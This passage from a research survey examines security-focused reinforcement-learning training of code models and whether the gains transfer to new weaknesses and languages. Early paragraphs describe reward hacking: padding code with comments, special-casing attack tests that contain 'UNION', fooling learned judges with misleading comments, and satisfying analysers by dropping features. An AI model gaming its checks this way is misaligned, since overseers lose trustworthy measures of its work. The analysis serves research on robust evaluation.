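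Length limits stop the crudest deletions of code. A model can meet a limit on the number of lines, like SecCoderX's, by padding its code with comments, although SecCoderX also compares syntax trees, which don't contain comments. The limit can also penalize a fix that needs many new lines.

Adding a second or third analyser to the reward helps only if the analysers miss different faults. Of the 21 vulnerable programs in Dai and colleagues' hand-checked sample, at least 7 would have passed CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer together. Combining analysers also combines their false alarms, and requiring a clean verdict from every analyser would have failed at least 6 of the 21 safe programs. An analyser used in the reward can no longer serve as an independent check.

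Attack tests check a program's behaviour, so hiding an unsafe call in a wrapper doesn't help it pass. A policy could still learn to recognise the attacks. If every SQL injection test contains the word `UNION`, a function can paste the user's text into its query, return an empty list whenever the text contains that word, and pass. Varying the attacks during training makes this harder. The tests also need to check for some correct behaviour, as CWEval's do, because otherwise an empty function would pass them all.

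A learned judge needs retraining because the policy's programs drift away from those the judge was trained on. The trainer collects recent rollouts, labels them and trains the judge further. The labels have to come from people or attack tests, because labels from the old judge would reproduce its blind spots in the new one. Better instructions may not be enough. The judge in *Steering RL Training* was told to distrust comments but still had difficulty with misleading ones. A retrained judge also scores on a different scale, so a fall in average reward may only mean that the new judge is stricter.

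If the team uses its second checker to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep, the final model will tend to be one that happens to score well on that checker. The team then needs a third checker to measure the result it publishes.

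## Testing whether the gains reach new weaknesses and languages

An independent checker makes a score more trustworthy, but the score still measures performance only on the tasks in the test. A model that has learned to parameterise queries may do so in any Python product search and still produce C code that writes past the end of a buffer. A security gain can carry over or fail to carry over in five separate ways.

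| The gain carries over to | Published tests |
|---|---|
| New prompts about weaknesses in the training data | ReaL and LPO on held-out tasks, ProSec on CyberSecEval |
| A checker that training didn't use | SecCoderX on CyberSecEval and CWEval, PurpCode on CodeLMSec and CWEval |
| Types of weakness missing from the training data | LPO with the tested CWEs removed |
| Other programming languages | SRCode on Python, DiSCo and PurpCode on C and C++ |
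| Whole repositories and agent work | Kadam's tests of agents, though mostly of models without security training |

### New prompts for known weaknesses

Gains should carry over most easily to new prompts. DiSCo's own test set is the clearest example, because GPT-4o wrote its 200 tasks in the same way as the training tasks. On these tasks, LPO cut the share of insecure programs from 27–42 percent, depending on the model, to 13–18 percent. There may have been little room for further improvement, because CodeQL and Bandit still flagged 12.7 percent of DiSCo's "secure" programs, and a model that copied such programs perfectly would reproduce their faults.

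Xu and colleagues report ProSec's results by language. Their 694 test tasks cover 38 combinations of language and weakness. ProSec generates its training tasks from such combinations, so the languages aren't new to the model. The table shows the change in the share of vulnerable programs, in percentage points.

| Model | C | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | −34.7 | −26.9 | −36.5 | −17.0 | −14.8 |
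| Phi-3-mini | −27.9 | −9.5 | −14.5 | −24.0 | −9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −11.5 | +0.4 | −21.8 | −15.8 | −13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −7.3 | −1.4 | −13.1 | −5.2 | −12.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | −15.1 | −19.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Phi-4-mini improved by 7.3 points on average, but almost all of that came from C and C++. Qwen improved everywhere except C++. No language was hard for every model, so the uneven gains probably depend on how each model handles each language. Since ProSec's pairs come from the model's own repairs, a model that seldom repairs its Java code would have few Java pairs to learn from. Counting each model's pairs by language would test this.

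Averages can hide single weaknesses in the same way, such as the command injections and hard-coded passwords that StarCoder2 kept writing after LPO.

### The same models under a new checker

Wu and colleagues tested three methods on CyberSecEval, which checks for insecure patterns, and on CWEval, which runs attacks. The figures below show the change in security rate, in points, from the untrained model.

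| Method | CodeLlama-7B, CyberSecEval | CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | Qwen-3B, CyberSecEval | Qwen-3B, CWEval | Qwen-7B, CyberSecEval | Qwen-7B, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec | +12.6 | −7.6 | +9.3 | −18.2 | +7.7 | −6.3 |
| SafeCoder | +14.6 | −2.5 | +7.9 | −14.1 | +6.4 | −14.1 |
| SecCoderX | +9.1 | +0.8 | +6.3 | +9.3 | +7.9 | +5.1 |

ProSec and SafeCoder raised the security rate on CyberSecEval and lowered it on CWEval for every model. Part of the fall must come from broken programs, since CWEval's security tests expect some correct behaviour. SecCoderX did better on both benchmarks, and neither uses the judge used to train it, though CodeLlama gained only one task on CWEval. The benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their checkers, and running both checkers on the same programs would separate these effects.

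All of this concerns C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python, the same five languages as SecCoderX's training tasks. The result doesn't show whether the gains extend to Go or PHP.

A checker can also be new because it looks for more kinds of weakness. SafeCoder's researchers checked each program only for the weakness its prompt was meant to provoke, while *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* counts any fault that CodeQL or Bandit reports. By this count, SafeCoder made three of four models worse on the 81 Python tasks in LLMSecEval, a set of security-sensitive tasks. CodeLlama's share of insecure programs rose from 47.8 to 69.2 percent. Some of the extra faults may come from more complete programs, since the models solve more ordinary exercises after SafeCoder's training than before it. Even so, the result is far from the 90 percent security rate in SafeCoder's own tests.

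### Removing the tested weaknesses from the training data

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* also provides the most direct test on new weakness types. The researchers removed all DiSCo pairs for every CWE that appears in SecurityEval or LLMSecEval, then trained StarCoder2-7B with LPO on the remaining pairs. The table compares the result with other versions of the same model.

| Training | Insecure on SecurityEval | Faults per 100 programs | Insecure on LLMSecEval | Faults per 100 programs |
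|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 86 | 65.8% | 141 |
| LPO, all of DiSCo | 11.4% | 20 | 12.6% | 22 |
| LPO, tested CWEs removed | 16.6% | 27 | 18.5% | 32 |
| Fine-tuning, all of DiSCo | 31.6% | 57 | 40.1% | 69 |

LPO lowered the share of insecure code on SecurityEval by 44.9 points when trained on the full data and by 39.7 points when the tested CWEs were left out. That is 88 percent of the full gain; on LLMSecEval, the figure was 89 percent. The model trained without the tested CWEs still did much better than one fine-tuned on examples of them. The researchers credit the breadth of DiSCo, because they consider security issues "intertwined".

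The main reason for doubt is that many of the 431 CWEs in DiSCo are closely related. For example, operating system command injection (CWE-78) is a narrower case of command injection (CWE-77), and the fix is often the same. If only CWE-78 appears in the tests, pairs about CWE-77 would stay in the training data.

A pair can also teach a fix that its label doesn't mention. In DiSCo's TLS example, labelled CWE-327, the secure program also adds a ten-second timeout to a web request. Bandit reports missing timeouts under CWE-400, but deleting every pair labelled CWE-400 would leave this one, which teaches the model to avoid that warning. GPT-4o's revisions probably added many such fixes, because the feedback listed every fault the analysers had found. The test also counts any reported fault, so some of the faults that disappeared may belong to types that were never removed from training.

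CodeQL and Bandit also guided revisions to the training data and graded the output. Training on all of DiSCo without those revisions left 30.7 percent of the SecurityEval programs insecure, compared with 16.6 percent after training on revised data that excluded the tested weaknesses. Revising the data to match the analysers' findings evidently helped more than including the tested weaknesses, though the revisions did fix real faults.

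Removing pairs also made the dataset smaller, so the loss of five or six points may be partly due to having fewer examples rather than to the missing weaknesses. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the loss comes from dataset size. The experiment used one model and one language, and it measured only security, so some of the programs counted as secure may not work.

I think it is decent evidence that LPO's gain doesn't come from memorising fixes, but weak evidence about whether the gain extends to weaknesses unrelated to those in the training data.

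### From one language to another

*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* directly tests whether the gains carry over to another language. It trains models on PrimeVul+, which consists of C and C++ code, and also tests them on CWEval's Python tasks. These are the percentage-point gains in the share of programs that were both working and secure.

| Model and training | C and C++ | Python |
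|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, imitation | +3.8 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, imitation | +5.8 | +2.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B, imitation | +13.4 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SRCode | +9.6 | +9.2 |

Every model improved in Python, and SRCode's gain there nearly matched its gain in C and C++. But there were very few Python tasks. SRCode's score rose from 45.0 to 54.2 percent, which looks like 9 tasks out of 20 before training and 13 out of 24 after, so the two versions may not have been tested on quite the same set. The extra successes could also be programs that were already secure and now work, since the model also improved on ordinary Python problems, from 65.9 to 69.5 percent on HumanEval Pro.

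In the opposite direction the results are worse. The same paper tested models trained on DiSCo, which is all Python, on C and C++.

| Model | CWEval, before and after | CodeLMSec, before and after | CyberSecEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 21.2%, 15.4% | 73.4%, 76.4% | 60.9%, 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28.9%, 23.1% | 75.9%, 80.0% | 61.9%, 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.0%, 21.2% | 57.4%, 84.0% | 57.9%, 57.4% |

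All three models solved two or three fewer CWEval tasks and scored slightly lower on CyberSecEval. They improved only on CodeLMSec, which grades code with CodeQL and doesn't test whether the code works. DeepSeek-Coder gained 27 points on CodeLMSec even though it wrote fewer programs that were both secure and working.

The tests of transfer from C to Python and from Python to C used different data and different training methods, so they don't establish that security training transfers only from C to Python. One-way transfer is plausible, because path traversal and command injection occur in both languages, while Python code gives little practice in managing memory. A fair comparison would apply one method to equal amounts of each language.

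PurpCode, which also trained on Python, scored 52 percent on the Python tasks and 25 percent on C and C++. The comparison has no C and C++ score for its 14-billion-parameter starting model, so the low score could mean that the gains didn't transfer or that the model was already weak in C before this training.

### Repositories and agents

The evaluations of LPO, ProSec, SRCode and SecCoderX use single functions and short programs. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* names SWE-bench and RepoEval, two benchmarks built from real repositories, as better tests of whether models become safer without losing usefulness.

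Gains on short tasks may not carry over to repositories, where the safe version of a function often depends on a check in another file. The surrounding code may also counteract habits learned from isolated functions, since coding agents wrote less secure code when they extended an insecure code base. An agent can also run an analyser and correct its own work, which might make the training unnecessary or might complement it. Xu and colleagues expect it to complement the training, because a trained model could need fewer rounds of correction and the agent could catch cases that training missed. They leave the combination to future work.

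### Hidden knowledge or general caution

If some of the transfer is real, one explanation is that the model could already write secure code and training made it do so by default. Wu and colleagues favour this view, arguing that a suitable reward is enough to bring out the model's latent knowledge.

The best evidence for it is that models can often repair their own programs once somebody names the fault, which ProSec relies on. Xu and colleagues measured this on Phi-3-mini by feeding it an analyser's findings and letting it revise. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 40.8 percent to 31.4 with up to three revisions, 26.3 with five and 19.4 with ten. The ProSec-trained model reached 25.0 percent on its first attempt. Training therefore achieved about what five corrections did, and the corrections changed no weights. (Some revisions may have satisfied the analyser by dropping a feature.)

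The other explanation is that training teaches general caution, such as validating every input, wrapping calls in `try` blocks and avoiding libraries with a bad reputation. This would also reduce faults in types of weakness the model never saw in training. The LPO models' needless wrappers fit this explanation, as does another of ProSec's experiments. Xu and colleagues varied how many ordinary pairs, in which normal code beats hardened code, they mixed with the security pairs. With only a tenth of the ordinary pairs, the share of vulnerable programs dropped to 5.9 percent, but the score on ordinary coding tasks fell from 42.8 to 15.3 percent. With seven tenths, 25.6 percent of programs were vulnerable and the coding score was 45.1 percent. Security pairs on their own evidently push a model towards code that rarely triggers analyser warnings but also rarely works, although a score as low as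 15.3 percent suggests damage beyond caution.

The two explanations make different predictions about authorisation. Here is what a merely cautious model might write when a user asks to delete an account:

```python
def delete_account(db, user, account_id):
    if not isinstance(account_id, int) or account_id <= 0:
        raise ValueError("Invalid account")
    db.delete("accounts", account_id)
```

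The function validates its input but lets any user delete anyone's account. A model with hidden knowledge of authorisation would check that the user owns the account, as long as the prompt or the surrounding code shows who owns it.

Caution should help with some memory-safety faults but not others. Checking an index against the length of an array prevents a read past its end. It doesn't prevent use after free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, because there is no suspicious input to reject. Caution can also lead a model to add the wrong check, as when Islam and colleagues' model added a null check where the code needed a size check. If hidden knowledge explains the gains, training should reduce both out-of-bounds reads and use after free, but only in code that the model could already repair after a hint.

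Hidden knowledge and caution probably both contribute to the gains. The revision experiment is hard to explain without hidden knowledge. In C and C++, DiSCo led to cleaner CodeQL reports but fewer programs that were both working and secure, which looks more like caution. LPO's held-out experiment can't distinguish between the two, since either would reduce the number of warnings.

### A sounder held-out test

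A better way to hold out weaknesses is to remove a whole branch of the CWE catalogue, which arranges its entries in a tree. SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, for example, all sit below CWE-74, a broad entry for injection. A trainer could remove that branch from the training data, then repeat the experiment with access control and again with memory errors. Labels alone aren't enough to identify what to remove, as the timeout example shows, so the trainer would also search the remaining pairs for fixes that belong to the missing branch.

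Three comparison models would make the result easier to interpret:

- one trained on all the data, to show the full gain;
- one trained after deleting an equal number of random pairs, to show the cost of having less data;
- the untrained model with the fault named and a chance to revise, to show which held-out weaknesses it could already repair.

If the gains on held-out weaknesses occur mainly where the model could make the repair before training, that suggests training drew out knowledge the model already had. Testing it on harmless tasks would show whether it had become more cautious in general, because it would then add needless checks there too.

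The grading should combine unit tests, exploit tests and an analyser not used in training, all on the same programs. The results need to be separate for each weakness and language, which takes more tasks than current benchmarks have. CWEval, for example, has 119 in total. A simple comparison needs nearly 400 tasks for one weakness to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 50 to 20 percent takes about 40 tasks.

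The trainer should also repeat each run with several random seeds. A five-point gap between two single runs, like the one in the LPO experiment, could result from the missing weaknesses or from ordinary variation between runs.

### Small models and frontier models

The models in these transfer tests are small. LPO uses models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, ProSec uses 1 to 7 billion, and SRCode and SecCoderX use 3 to 7 billion. PurpCode goes up to 32 billion, but its cross-language figures come from the 14-billion version.

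Even within this range, size alone doesn't predict the gain. Phi-3-mini and Phi-4-mini are about the same size and started with similar shares of vulnerable code, but ProSec improved Phi-3-mini by 17.1 points on average and Phi-4-mini by 7.3. We therefore can't reliably predict a frontier model's gain from results on models like these.

If training mainly gets models to use knowledge they already have, a frontier model has more to draw on but may already use more of it. A reminder isn't always enough to get a model to use the rest, since models such as GPT-5.4 still failed on many of Einstein and colleagues' difficult prompts after being told which weaknesses to avoid. Experiments on 7-billion-parameter models can't show whether training on other weaknesses would help frontier models with such prompts.
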